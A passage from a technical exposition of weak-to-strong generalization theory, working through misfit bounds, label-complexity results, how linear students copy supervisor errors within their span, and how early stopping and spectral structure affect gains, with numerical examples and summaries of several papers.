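The constant 4 can't be lowered. The two-bit student has features 1, x₁ and x₂, so if the target is x₁ + 0.5x₁x₂, ε is 0.25. If the supervisor outputs x₁ + x₁x₂, the misfit is 1, exactly 4ε. Supervisor and student each have an error of 0.25, so the gain is zero. If the supervisor outputs x₁ + 0.9x₁x₂, the misfit is 0.81, just below the threshold. The supervisor's error falls to 0.16 while the student's stays at 0.25, so the student is worse. In both cases the supervisor exaggerates the nonlinear term and the student omits it. Omitting the term is as bad as doubling it and worse than any smaller exaggeration.

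The lower bound also holds for any convex V. In the proof of the misfit theorem, the gain is the misfit plus 2c, where c is the average of (f − s)·(s − g). If f* is the function in V nearest the target, then f − s is the sum of (f* − s) and (f − f*). Because f* is in V, the same small-step argument as before shows that the first part contributes at least zero to c. The second contributes at least −√(ε × misfit), by Cauchy–Schwarz.

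This bound is never weaker than the explicit version of Charikar and colleagues' theorem. Suppose the target is x₁ + 0.1x₁x₂ and the supervisor outputs x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.6x₁x₂. Then ε is 0.01 and the misfit is 0.36. The explicit theorem guarantees a gain of about 0.16, while this bound guarantees 0.24, which is the actual gain.

### How pessimistic is the worst case?

The gain reaches its lower bound only when the nonlinear part of the target and the dropped part of the labels have the same shape. If the two parts are perpendicular, the gain equals the misfit for any ε. This can happen when a supervisor has learned none of the target's nonlinear part.

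Near-linearity may help explain why gains tracked misfits so closely in synthetic tests, even when the student's representation was imperfect. Yao and colleagues, for example, built targets from a 16-layer network and used representations from an eight-layer network for the student and a two-layer network for the supervisor. Gains still clustered around the misfit, measured in KL divergence. A small departure from linearity, ε, would still produce this clustering, so the clustering alone doesn't show how linear the targets were.

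Real data look less favourable. Charikar and colleagues report each supervisor's error minus the misfit, alongside the student's error, for eight supervisors on each of three molecular datasets. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives the amount by which the misfit exceeds the gain. It is positive in all 24 cases:

| Dataset | Misfit minus gain | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.04 to 0.17 | 1.07 to 1.24 |
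| ESOL | 1.14 to 3.43 | 1.39 to 3.44 |
| FreeSolv | 0.09 to 6.53 | 3.84 to 10.45 |

Finite samples may explain some of the amount by which the misfit exceeds the gain. But supervisors trained on true labels have probably also learned some of the nonlinear part of the true function, which makes the misfit larger than the gain. Treating the misfit as a lower bound would have overstated the gain slightly on Lipop and by a lot on most of the other datasets.

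### Two truths behind the same data

An experimenter without true labels can measure the misfit but not ε. Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabelled data, and no number of trained students, can make up for the missing labels. Their proof uses the two cases mentioned earlier, here called worlds A and B.

Let u, z and v be independent fair ±1 bits, and let the student's linear span contain u and z but not v. Suppose two worlds differ only in their targets, which have opposite signs. In both worlds, the supervisor outputs 2u + z + v. The student learns 2u + z and drops v, so the misfit is 1.

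| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Target | ½u + v | −½u − v |
| Supervisor minus target | 1.5u + z | 2.5u + z + 2v |
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student minus target | 1.5u + z − v | 2.5u + z + v |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | +3 |

Dropping v hurts in world A, where v is correct, but helps in world B, where the supervisor has v with the wrong sign.

Any method without true labels, even one that trains many students and uses random choices, behaves identically in the two worlds. If p is the probability that it predicts a gain, it is wrong with probability p in world A and 1 − p in world B, so its error probability is at least ½ in at least one of them.

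Knowing ε doesn't help either, since it is 1 in both worlds. The interval derived above runs from 1 − 2 = −1 to 1 + 2 = 3, and the two worlds are at its ends. Li and Cai prove a more general interval for an experimenter who starts with a rough guess at the target and assumes a limit on how far the guess's nonlinear part is from the target's. A good guess moves the interval and makes it narrower. They stress that the limit is an outside assumption that disagreement among supervisors can't confirm.

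The supervisor is much more accurate in world A than in world B, so knowing its accuracy would be enough to tell those two worlds apart. But Li and Cai give a second pair of worlds in which the supervisor's accuracy is the same. The target is u + v + 2z in one world and u + v − 2z in the other. The supervisor has only the feature u and fits it correctly to true labels, so it outputs u and has an error of 5 in both. The student has a single feature, proportional to u − v + 2z, and ε is 10/3 in both. The gain is 1/6 in the first world and −5/2 in the second. An experimenter who knew the supervisor's error, ε and exactly how the supervisor was trained still couldn't tell whether the student had improved on it.

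### Settling the sign with true labels

A modest number of true labels can resolve the ambiguity, without any estimate of ε. Write q for the weak label minus the student's output. For a linear student,

gain = misfit − 2 × average of f·q

The misfit is already known, so only one average remains to be estimated. The experimenter draws n random inputs, obtains a true label for each, multiplies the label by q and averages the products. Random noise in the labels does not bias the estimate as long as it averages to zero on every input.

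Li and Cai bound the error of this estimate. With m supervisors, it is at most

2τ·√(2·log(2m/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. If the labels and the values of q are bounded, τ can be the largest possible label times the largest possible q, both in absolute value. When every gain is at least γ in size, whether positive or negative, the estimates all have the right sign, with the same probability, if

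n > 8τ²·log(2m/δ)/γ²

Four times as many labels are enough for error bars that exclude zero.

In the two-world example, the target never exceeds 1.5 in size and q is ±1, so τ is 1.5. The smaller gain has size 1. For one supervisor and a 5% risk of error, 67 labels are enough to get the sign right and 266 are enough to certify it. These numbers are conservative. If the experimenter knew that worlds A and B were the only possibilities, one noiseless label would be enough, because the label times v is always positive in A and negative in B.

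Small gains take many samples to confirm. With a gain of 0.1 instead of 1 and the same τ, the two figures rise a hundredfold, to about 6,600 and 26,600. Li and Cai prove a matching lower bound for the worst case, so a better estimator can't avoid the dependence on 1/γ². But the number of samples needed doesn't grow with the number of coordinates in the student's representation, so certifying the gain is much easier than estimating ε by training a second student on true labels, which may mean fitting thousands of weights.

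The number of labels needed grows much more slowly than the number of supervisors tested. In Li and Cai's simulations, with a 10% risk of getting any sign wrong, it rose from 175 to 749 as the number of supervisors with independent dropped components went from 2 to 256. When the dropped components were duplicates, it stayed at about 100 to 110.

The bound holds simultaneously for every weighted average of the supervisors (with non-negative weights that sum to one), so an experimenter can use the same true labels to choose a mixture and to certify it. An ordinary confidence interval computed from those labels after the choice would be too optimistic. A systematic error in the "true" labels is more serious, because collecting more data does not remove it. If the people supplying the labels share a mistake, the method measures progress towards the mistaken target.

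### What ε depends on

A target has no single ε. The value depends on the loss, the layer and the inputs.

The loss matters because "linear" can refer to different quantities. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are exactly x₁ + x₂ + x₃, for three fair ±1 bits. Logistic regression, which is linear in the log-odds, can represent this target perfectly. Linear regression on the probabilities can't, because they are approximately

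0.5 + 0.171(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 0.060x₁x₂x₃

The last term leaves an ε of about 0.0036. Even an ε this small means that a gain is not guaranteed when the misfit is below about 0.014.

Moving the probe to another layer changes both ε and the misfit. In the France and Spain example, suppose the target is truth as written, h₁h₂, and the supervisor adds an error of 0.5r, where r is an independent ±1 bit that the student doesn't represent. At the two-coordinate layer, the student learns nothing, the misfit is 1.25, and the gain is −0.75. At the next layer, which stores the product h₁h₂, the misfit falls to 0.25 and the gain rises to 0.25. Choosing the layer with the larger misfit would therefore give the lower gain.

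The choice of inputs can be even more misleading, because a student may be trained on one distribution and used on another. With the same two-coordinate layer and supervisor, if 99% of the training sentences are affirmative instead of the earlier 90%, ε is only about 0.04 and the student learns 0.98h₂. Its misfit is 0.29, well above 4ε, so a gain is certain, and the actual gain is 0.21.

The student is then tested on sentences, half of which are negated. It gives the wrong sign on every negated sentence, as some real truth probes do, and its error rises to 1.96. The supervisor's error is still 0.25, so the gain is −1.71. The earlier certificate was correct only for the training distribution.

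The new ε is 1, and the new error is nearly twice that because the student's weights are no longer the best linear fit. For the same reason, the misfit theorem and the 4ε rule don't apply to the student on the new sentences, even with the new ε. Its disagreement with the supervisor jumps from 0.29 to 2.21. An experimenter can see that jump without true labels, but can't tell from it which of the two models has gone wrong.

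## What happens when the supervisor's errors are linearly decodable too?

If ε is zero, the target is exactly linearly decodable and the student can't do worse than its supervisor, but it may do no better. The gain is then ‖Qe‖², the mean square of the part of the supervisor's error e that lies outside the student's linear span S. A linearly decodable target doesn't guarantee that this part is large.

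### What the student copies

A linear student fitted fully to the weak labels keeps any error that lies in S, because dropping it would worsen the fit. More weak labels don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the same projection. Training a fresh copy of the same model on the student's labels doesn't help either. The student's outputs are already in S, so the copy reproduces them exactly.

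A less accurate supervisor can therefore be the better choice. Suppose supervisor A has a squared error of 0.1, all of it inside S, and supervisor B has a squared error of 1.01, of which only 0.01 is inside S. B's error is about ten times A's, but B's student has an error of 0.01, while A's student has an error of 0.1. If the two supervisors' errors are perpendicular, the most accurate mixture of their labels gives B about 9% of the weight, while the mixture that produces the best student gives B about 91%.

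Li and Cai prove that weighting supervisors by their own errors can leave the student with arbitrarily many times more error above the floor ε than the best weighting would. In their simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions, and 0.34 when they were more structured. They leave open how often real supervisors resemble the second case.

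### A student with all of its supervisor's features

Suppose that every feature of the supervisor is also a feature of the student, or a weighted sum of the student's features. This is a natural picture of a stronger model, which represents everything the weaker one does and more besides. Suppose also that the supervisor, like the student, is a linear layer on a frozen representation. Then:

1. The supervisor's output g is a weighted sum of its features, so g is in S.
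2. The target f is in S by assumption, so the error e = g − f is in S too.
3. Nothing of e lies outside S, so Qe = 0 and the gain is zero.

For example, let the target be x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent fair ±1 bits. The supervisor has only the feature x₁, and the student has both. The supervisor's best output is x₁, so its error is −x₂ and its mean squared error is 1. The student can represent the error −x₂ because it has the feature x₂. With true labels, the student would give x₂ a weight of 1, but the weak labels are uncorrelated with x₂, so the student gives it a weight of zero.

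The first step alone makes the gain zero, because a student that can represent g will copy it, whatever the target is. A fully fitted linear student can therefore improve on its supervisor only if the weak labels contain something the student cannot express. This is an odd requirement for the stronger model, and assuming that the target is linearly decodable does not help meet it.

One way to avoid this problem is to use a supervisor that isn't linear in its features. Even turning a linear score into a yes/no answer is nonlinear, but it may add little, as the second of the two supervisors below illustrates.

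### Two supervisors, both right 75% of the time

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be independent fair ±1 bits. The target is x₁, and the student's features are a constant and the three bits. The first supervisor outputs −x₁ when x₂ = x₃ = 1 and x₁ otherwise. The second outputs the majority of the three bits. Each supervisor is wrong on two of the eight inputs, and a wrong answer is off by 2, so each has a mean squared error of 4 × ¼ = 1.

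Written as sums of products, the labels are:

- first supervisor: ½x₁ − ½x₁x₂ − ½x₁x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃
- second supervisor: ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

The student keeps the single bits and drops the products.

| | First supervisor | Second supervisor (majority) |
|---|---|---|
| Student learns | ½x₁ | ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) |
| Supervisor's squared error | 1 | 1 |
| Student's squared error | ¼ | ¾ |
| Gain in squared error | ¾ | ¼ |
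| Supervisor's accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Student's accuracy | 100% | 75% |

The first student recovers x₁ perfectly as a yes/no answer. Its remaining squared error comes from outputs that are half the right size. The sign of the second student's output always matches the majority, so that student makes exactly the same mistakes as its supervisor.

The second student still gains in squared error because its wrong answers are less confident. On the two inputs where the majority is wrong, the student is off by 1.5 instead of 2, which lowers the squared error from 4 to 2.25. On the other six inputs, the squared error rises from 0 to 0.25. The average squared error falls by ¼, although no answer changes.

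The majority supervisor outputs the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃, a linear score in features that the student shares. By dropping the triple product, the student recovers that score, up to scale. This removes the effect of rounding the score to yes or no, but not the error that was already in the score.

### Errors built from the student's own features

Burns and colleagues tested nested features directly, using activations from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The student and supervisors were all linear classifiers, but the student used every activation coordinate and each supervisor used only the first k. The supervisors learned from 10,000 examples with true labels, then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

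The students improved little on their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, which indicates that they copied mistakes. Agreement was below 100%, probably because of finite data and light regularization.

The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with true labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match the supervisors' accuracies. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. In a third test, the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 coordinates. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor's original labels, so it had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones. The split into errors inside and outside S predicts this result, although the experiment measured accuracy instead of squared error.

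The same paper reports a more extreme test that doesn't depend on a linear student. The researchers added a sentence to every prompt stating the supervisor's answer as an opinion, so the student could read the weak label directly from the input. The average performance gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the extra training term that rewards confidence.

In the paper's ordinary experiments, the largest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for a superhuman model, which could be very good at predicting what people would say. Whether it would copy human errors depends partly on how it represents people's opinions.

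### Estimating the overlap from representations

In practice, nobody chooses the supervisor's errors. Xue and colleagues estimate which ones the student will copy by comparing the two models' representations. They treat the supervisor as a linear layer trained on true labels, so its errors come mainly from parts of the target that its features can't express. Write P_w for projection onto the span of the supervisor's features and P_s for projection onto S. The supervisor misses (I − P_w)f, where I leaves a function unchanged, and the student copies whatever portion of this it can represent:

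average of (student − ceiling)² ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)f‖²

The ceiling here is the same student trained on true labels. The full theorem adjusts the two projections for regularization and includes only the directions in each representation that a finite sample can estimate well.

An example from the same paper shows how a partly shared signal behaves. The target y is Gaussian with variance 1. The supervisor's useful feature is √η·y + √(1−η)·ζ, where ζ is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 and η, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the signal. The student's useful feature is y itself. Least squares gives

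supervisor = η·y + √(η(1−η))·ζ

The supervisor's error has two parts, −(1−η)·y and √(η(1−η))·ζ, with mean squares (1−η)² and η(1−η). The student can represent the first part but not the second, so its mean squared error is (1−η)², compared with the supervisor's 1−η. With η = 0.6, the error falls from 0.4 to 0.16. The student then outputs 0.6y, which always has the right sign, as does the first student's output in the three-bit example.

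Both models in this example also have a very large number of pure noise coordinates. These let the student fit the weak labels almost exactly on its training data, including the ζ part. Memorizing ζ this way has almost no effect on the student's predictions for new inputs, because their noise coordinates are unrelated to those in training. The misfit is therefore close to zero on the training examples and about 0.24 on new ones, which equals the gain. An experimenter who measured misfit only on the training data would wrongly conclude that the student had copied everything.

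The formula contains the unknown target f. To avoid this, Xue and colleagues use the norm of P_s(I − P_w), which measures the largest overlap for any target of a given size and needs only unlabelled inputs. They tested it in three settings, each with one student and many supervisors:

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a molecular model | 150 small transformers | Three molecular properties | Output layer |
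| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Two sets of moral judgements | Output layer |
| Qwen-7B, a language model | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Whole model |

The last two settings together involve 52 language models. In all three settings, a larger overlap went with a larger student error. Among the smaller supervisors in the Qwen experiments, the overlap still predicted student error well, but the size of the supervisor's representation did not.

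Two features of the tests weaken them as evidence about copied errors. First, the researchers compared the overlap with the student's error, not with its gain. A supervisor whose features cover more of the task will usually have both a smaller overlap and better labels, so part of the correlation may reflect supervisor quality. Second, in the Qwen experiments, they tried up to 98 combinations of settings for each dataset and reported the best. Choosing that combination requires true labels, even though computing the overlap doesn't. But this choice doesn't seem to have created the correlation, which was still around 0.6 with the worst combination.

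### Noise in shared directions

A supervisor can have all the features it needs and still make errors because it learned from a small number of noisy labels. Dong and colleagues analyse this case. The supervisor has d_w independent feature directions and learns from n true labels with noise of variance σ². The student has d_s directions and learns from N weak labels. Let k be the number of directions they share (more generally, the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets). For Gaussian features, the average squared errors due to noise are

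supervisor: σ²·d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student: σ²·[k + (d_s/N)(d_w − k)] / (n − d_w − 1)

The student inherits all of the noise in the k shared directions, and adding more weak labels does not reduce it. In the other directions, the supervisor's errors act like random label noise, and the student retains only a fraction d_s/N of them.

The paper's simulations used 200 supervisor directions and 100 student directions. With 10,000 weak labels, the formulas give:

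| Shared directions | Share of the supervisor's noise error left in the student |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6% |
| 50 | 26% |
| 90 | 46% |

If all 200 of the supervisor's directions were also the student's, the share would be 100%, as the nested-features argument requires.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a supervisor and student using different features with two models that identify a car's make. The supervisor uses the car's shape, and the student uses the logo. Noise in the supervisor's training makes it misclassify cars with certain shapes. Those mistakes are almost unrelated to the logo, so they average out when the student learns which logo goes with which make.

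Weak labels aren't always worth using, even when the student outperforms its supervisor. In the simulations with 90 shared directions, the student outperformed its supervisor but did better when trained directly on the supervisor's n true labels. With 10 shared directions, weak training did better than direct training for moderate n but worse for large n. The student could also do worse than its supervisor when label noise was low enough to be comparable to the error from what the two models' features couldn't express.

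*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that this analysis keeps the student's representation fixed, so the analysis doesn't cover training that changes which errors the student can represent.

### Missing concepts and noisy labels

The difference between a concept the supervisor lacks and noise in what it has learned becomes explicit in work by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*. They study linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights one example at a time. If the supervisor can't represent part of the target and the student can, the student ends up worse than if it had trained on true labels, by

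½‖P_s(I − P_w)f‖²

This is half the quantity in Xue and colleagues' theorem, because Wu and colleagues define error with a factor of ½. They call it an irreducible alignment bias, where "alignment" refers to the geometry of the two representations, not to an AI system's goals. It remains even if both models train on unlimited data.

In the earlier example with the target x₁ + x₂, removing x₂ from the student's representation would leave the student's squared error at 1, but that error would then be part of ε. With x₂ in the representation, training on correct labels would remove the error, but training on this supervisor's labels never will.

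The supervisor's noise, however, carries over to the student in full only in directions the student has learned. Very little carries over in directions it has barely begun to learn, so partial training can produce a gain even when the two models' features are the same.

Wu and colleagues prove that, with enough weak labels, the student will beat its supervisor. But they assume that both models can represent everything relevant to the task, which sets the alignment bias to zero. The theorem therefore applies only to a supervisor that has the right concepts but noisy estimates. People who oversee systems they can't fully check may well lack a concept, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

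### When a change of data moves errors into the span

Whether an error lies inside S depends on the inputs as well as the models. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study tasks in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer, such as classifying animals when most cows appear in pastures and most camels in deserts. The minority of pictures with unusual backgrounds makes up a share *a* of the supervisor's labelled data and a share *b* of the unlabelled data on which the student trains. Both models can represent the target exactly, so all the errors come from noise in the supervisor's training.

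If the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, weak labels are unlimited and the test data are half minority, the errors are proportional to

supervisor: p + (½ − a)²·M

student: 1 + (b − a)²·M

M measures how far apart the two groups' backgrounds are, relative to the variation within each group. The number p is at least 2 and grows as the supervisor mixes more background features into its reading of the animal.

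With a = b, the student always does better than the supervisor. With a = 0.4, b = 0.1, p = 2 and M = 20, the supervisor's figure is 2.2 and the student's is 2.8, so the student does worse even with unlimited weak labels. For these two shares, the student does worse whenever M is above 12.5(p − 1).

Because of its noisy training, the supervisor uses the animal's features slightly differently depending on the background. A student without the background features can learn only the average of that dependence over its own training pictures. This average is an error in how the animal's features relate to the answer, and the student copies the error because it can represent it. The error is smallest when the student's pictures have the same mix of backgrounds as the supervisor's training data, where the supervisor's estimates are most precise, and it grows as the two mixes diverge.

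Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on four image datasets, using frozen image models with trained output layers. When the supervisor's training data had few or no minority examples, the average gain was positive on every dataset as long as the student's data was similarly imbalanced. Balancing the student's data, which is usually good practice, reduced the gain.

The paper's remedy was to retrain each student on the examples where it was most confident, with a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the weak labels less heavily. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, with relative gains of 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. When the supervisor's data was imbalanced and the student's was balanced, selecting confident examples tended to remove minority examples, which brought the student's data closer to the supervisor's mix.

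## Can a student drop errors it is able to represent?

A linear student fitted fully to the weak labels copies every supervisor error inside its span S. But training often stops early or penalizes large weights. In both cases the student learns some directions in S much faster than others, so it can leave out an error it could have represented.

### How fast a student learns each direction

Any representation has principal directions, which are axes that make its coordinates uncorrelated. Each direction's eigenvalue, λ, is the variance of the activations along it. A direction is prominent if its λ is large.

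Let u be one of these coordinates, rescaled to have mean square 1, so that the activation itself is √λ·u. If the student gives the activation a weight w, its output along this direction is c·u, with c = √λ·w. Let y be the coefficient of u in the weak labels. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with very small steps, changes w at a rate √λ·(y − c), so c changes at a rate λ·(y − c). A student that starts from zero weights and trains for a time t therefore reaches

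c = (1 − e^(−λt))·y

Suppose the target has size 1 and lies along a direction with λ = 1, while the supervisor adds an error of size 0.5 along a direction with λ = 0.01. Both directions are in S, so a fully trained student would have the same squared error as its supervisor, 0.25. A student that stops earlier can do much better:

| Training time t | Share of target learned | Share of error learned | Student's squared error |
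|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 1.0% | 0.135 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.9% | 0.0006 |
| 20 | 100% | 18.1% | 0.008 |
| 100 | 100% | 63.2% | 0.10 |
| 500 | 100% | 99.3% | 0.247 |

If the eigenvalues are swapped, so that the target lies along λ = 0.01 and the error along λ = 1, the student has learned 4.9% of the target and 99.3% of the error at t = 5. Its squared error is 1.15, worse than the supervisor's 0.25 and even worse than always outputting zero. No stopping time helps, because the student's error stays above 0.25 throughout training.

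In general, let f and e be the coefficients of the target and the supervisor's error along a direction, and let s be the share the student has learned. Then

student's error = sum over directions of (s·e − (1 − s)·f)²

If s were 1 for everything inside S and 0 for everything outside, this would be the earlier formula, ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qf‖². Early stopping makes the boundary gradual, and it discards correct components as well as errors. If the component of size 0.5 in the first example had belonged to the target, the supervisor would have had no error there, but stopping at t = 5 would have given the student a squared error of 0.23.

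Ridge regularization, which penalizes the squared size of the weights, filters less sharply than early stopping. With a penalty of strength r, the share learned is λ/(λ + r). The best penalty for the first example is about 0.07, which keeps 93% of the target and 12.5% of the error. The student's squared error is then 0.008, more than ten times the error with the best stopping time.

### Why a small supervisor's errors fall in minor directions

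The example placed the supervisor's error in a minor direction by assumption. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, describe a setting in which this happens without that assumption. Their supervisor and student are both two-layer networks with a random first layer, and only the output layer is trained. They draw their features from the same distribution, but the student has far more of them. The supervisor learns from unlimited true labels, so its errors come only from having too few features.

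Suppose the input has one coordinate with variance 1, which is the target, and 1,000 others with variance 0.01. The supervisor has 100 features, each a random weighted sum of all 1,001 coordinates. It can't isolate the target coordinate, because any combination of its features that contains this coordinate also contains small amounts of the others. Its squared error is about 0.083, according to formulas in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026). Of this, 0.076 is spread over the other 1,000 coordinates, and 0.007 arises because the supervisor's output along the target coordinate is about 8% too small.

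A very wide student can represent each coordinate separately. If it stops training at t = 5, it has learned the target coordinate almost completely and the others hardly at all, so its error is about 0.0083, a tenth of the supervisor's. If it trains to the end, its error rises to 0.083, the same as the supervisor's.

Medvedev and colleagues prove that in a linear model of this kind, the student's error can scale as the square of the supervisor's, up to logarithmic factors. In their simulations, with supervisors of 128 to 4,096 features, the fitted exponent was 2.03. For networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, they prove an exponent of 1.49, and simulations gave 1.85. The simulations used the best stopping time for each supervisor, which an experimenter could find only with true labels.

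The general theorem behind these results assumes that the target lies entirely within the student's top K directions. The gain is largest when the eigenvalues drop sharply after those directions, because training can then stop after the student has learned the target and before it learns much else.

### The quadratic limit

The square is also roughly the best that such a student can achieve. Scale the target to have mean square 1, so that always outputting zero gives an error of 1, and let L be the supervisor's error. Medvedev and colleagues assume that the supervisor couldn't get closer to the truth just by scaling its outputs down, and that the student couldn't get closer to the weak labels that way. They prove that

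student's error ≥ ¼·(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² ≥ ¾·L²

For a supervisor fitted by least squares, the bound follows from the geometry of functions as vectors:

1. Let s now denote the student's output and g the weak labels. Since scaling s down brings it no closer to g, the mean square of s is at most the average of s·g. This is the same as saying that s lies in a ball with centre g/2 and radius ‖g‖/2.
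2. Least squares makes the supervisor's error perpendicular to its output, so ‖g‖² = 1 − L, and the average of f·g is also 1 − L.
3. The distance from the target f to the ball's centre is therefore ½√(1 + 3L). Subtracting the radius, ½√(1 − L), gives the smallest possible distance from the student to the target, and squaring that gives the bound.

| Supervisor's error | Lowest possible student error |
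|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 |

A student can be far more accurate than an accurate supervisor, but not far more accurate than one that has barely learned the task. Medvedev and colleagues prove a slightly weaker bound, ¼·L², for a chain of students, each learning from the one before, so repeating the process doesn't remove the limit.

The bound holds for any features, including pretrained ones, and for any convex penalty that is smallest at zero. It does not cover a student that starts from a pretrained output layer, because such a student may already be better at the task than its supervisor. This exception matters for language models, which often have some ability at a task before weak supervision begins.

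The first example fits the limit if the supervisor's outputs are scaled to 80%. Without scaling, the supervisor had an error of 0.25 and its student had an error of 0.0006, which also seems to break the limit. Because the supervisor output the whole target plus an error, scaling would have lowered its own error to 0.20. The student's error at t = 5 would then have been 0.043, close to 0.2² and above the bound of 0.034.

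A supervisor that has fitted noise in its training labels can likewise gain from scaling down, so the limit doesn't apply to it either. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses such supervisors in a model where both the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients shrink as power laws. A poorly regularized supervisor's error may never fall as its training data grow, but its student's error can still fall at the best rate any method could guarantee. This requires the student's regularization and size to restrict it to effectively fewer directions than the supervisor has fitted, which is an unusual sense of "stronger". The student can't improve on the rate of an optimally tuned supervisor.

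### Accuracy can improve much more

The limit applies to squared error, not to accuracy. Let x and z be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and let the target be x. A supervisor that outputs 0.01x + 0.1z has the right sign only 53% of the time. If z lies in a minor direction and the student learns all of the x term but only 1% of the z term, the student outputs 0.01x + 0.001z and has the right sign 97% of the time. Yet its squared error is 0.980, barely below the supervisor's 0.990.

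Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that a student's accuracy can approach 100% when it trains on enough weak labels, even if those labels are close to random guessing and the student has all of the supervisor's features, so it could reproduce the supervisor's errors. The student has more coordinates than weak labels, so many sets of weights fit the labels exactly. Training runs without early stopping and selects the smallest weights, which favours prominent directions. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its supervisor once the weak labels greatly outnumber the coordinates. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), where the two models share all their features and train without a penalty, the number of weak labels also determines whether the student improves.

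The near-perfect accuracy depends on the true direction being one of the student's most prominent principal directions. Wu and Sahai write that real targets rarely align with principal directions, and that when they don't, the improvement would be from one middling accuracy to another.

### Where the improvement stops

Oliveira and Paquette work out how the gain depends on the stopping time and on the target's place in the spectrum. Their inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, where the principal directions of a very wide student are spherical harmonics. These are functions grouped by degree, like polynomials: degree 1 is linear, degree 2 is quadratic, and so on. For ReLU units, the eigenvalue of degree k shrinks like 1/d^(k+1), so in high dimensions the student learns degree 2 long before degree 4. (Odd degrees from 3 upwards have an eigenvalue of zero, so the student never learns them.)

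A supervisor with d^α features can fit harmonics of degree below α. If the target has a single degree k below α, the supervisor's error L is of order 1/d^(α−k), and a student whose training stops at the right time has an error of order L². Medvedev and colleagues' proof holds for networks of finite input dimension but requires a much wider supervisor, with at least about d^(2k) features. Oliveira and Paquette's results describe the limit of large d and assume the features behave like Gaussian variables with the same covariances. Their simulations match the formulas closely.

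With a degree-2 target and α = 7, for example, L is of order 1/d⁵. The student's error then depends on how far up the degrees it has trained:

| Highest degree learned before stopping | Order of the student's error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (target not yet learned) |
| 2 or 4 | L² |
| 6 | L^1.4 |
| 8 | L (no improvement) |

The supervisor's errors are concentrated near the limit of its capacity, around degree 7 here. A student that trains past that point copies them.

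When the target mixes several degrees, the student must use the same stopping time for all of them. Oliveira and Paquette give an example with a large degree-2 part and a very small degree-4 part, both within the supervisor's capacity. By the time the student has learned the degree-4 part, it has also begun to copy the supervisor's degree-4 errors, so its lowest possible error is of order L^(5/3) instead of L².

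A part of the target beyond the supervisor's capacity is more damaging. With d³ features, the supervisor can't learn the degree-4 part, and if that part's mean square is of order 1/d, so is the supervisor's error. The student's features include degree 4, but the weak labels contain almost none of the missing part. Early stopping removes errors the supervisor added but can't supply a concept the supervisor lacks, so no stopping time reduces the error by more than a constant factor.

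### Decodable along a prominent direction

If no direction is more prominent than another, early stopping and ridge penalties can only shrink the student's whole output. In the first example, if both directions had the same eigenvalue, the error could fall only from 0.25 to 0.20. Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove more generally, in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, that in ridge regression with equally prominent directions, the student can outperform its supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was too weak.

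They then give the student one favoured direction, as pretraining might do, whose correlation with the target is ζ. With the penalties fixed, this lowers the student's error by an amount proportional to ζ². In simulations where the supervisor's penalty was already optimal, students with a larger ζ outperformed the supervisor, but students with a small ζ never did, whatever penalty they used.

Gains from early stopping or regularization therefore depend on a stronger assumption than linear decodability, namely that the target is decodable along prominent directions and most of the supervisor's errors are not. Prominence depends on how the representation is scaled, even when its span S stays the same. Multiplying one coordinate by 10 leaves S unchanged but multiplies that coordinate's eigenvalue by 100, which would raise λ from 0.01 to 1. A linear probe trained to completion on plentiful true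 labels would decode the target perfectly in both the first example and its reversed version, but stopping the student at t = 5 cuts the squared error to 0.0006 in the first and raises it to 1.15 in the second.

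## Are gains provable without a linearly decodable target?

Gains are provable without a linearly decodable target, at least for classification. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proves a guarantee that depends on which inputs resemble one another and on whether the student treats similar inputs alike, with no reference to linear features.

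### Neighbours that correct a wrong label

The theorem starts from a rule that defines which inputs are neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. It has two conditions. The first, consistency, requires the student to give an input and its neighbours the same answer. The second, expansion, requires the correctly labelled inputs to have enough wrongly labelled neighbours with the same true answer.

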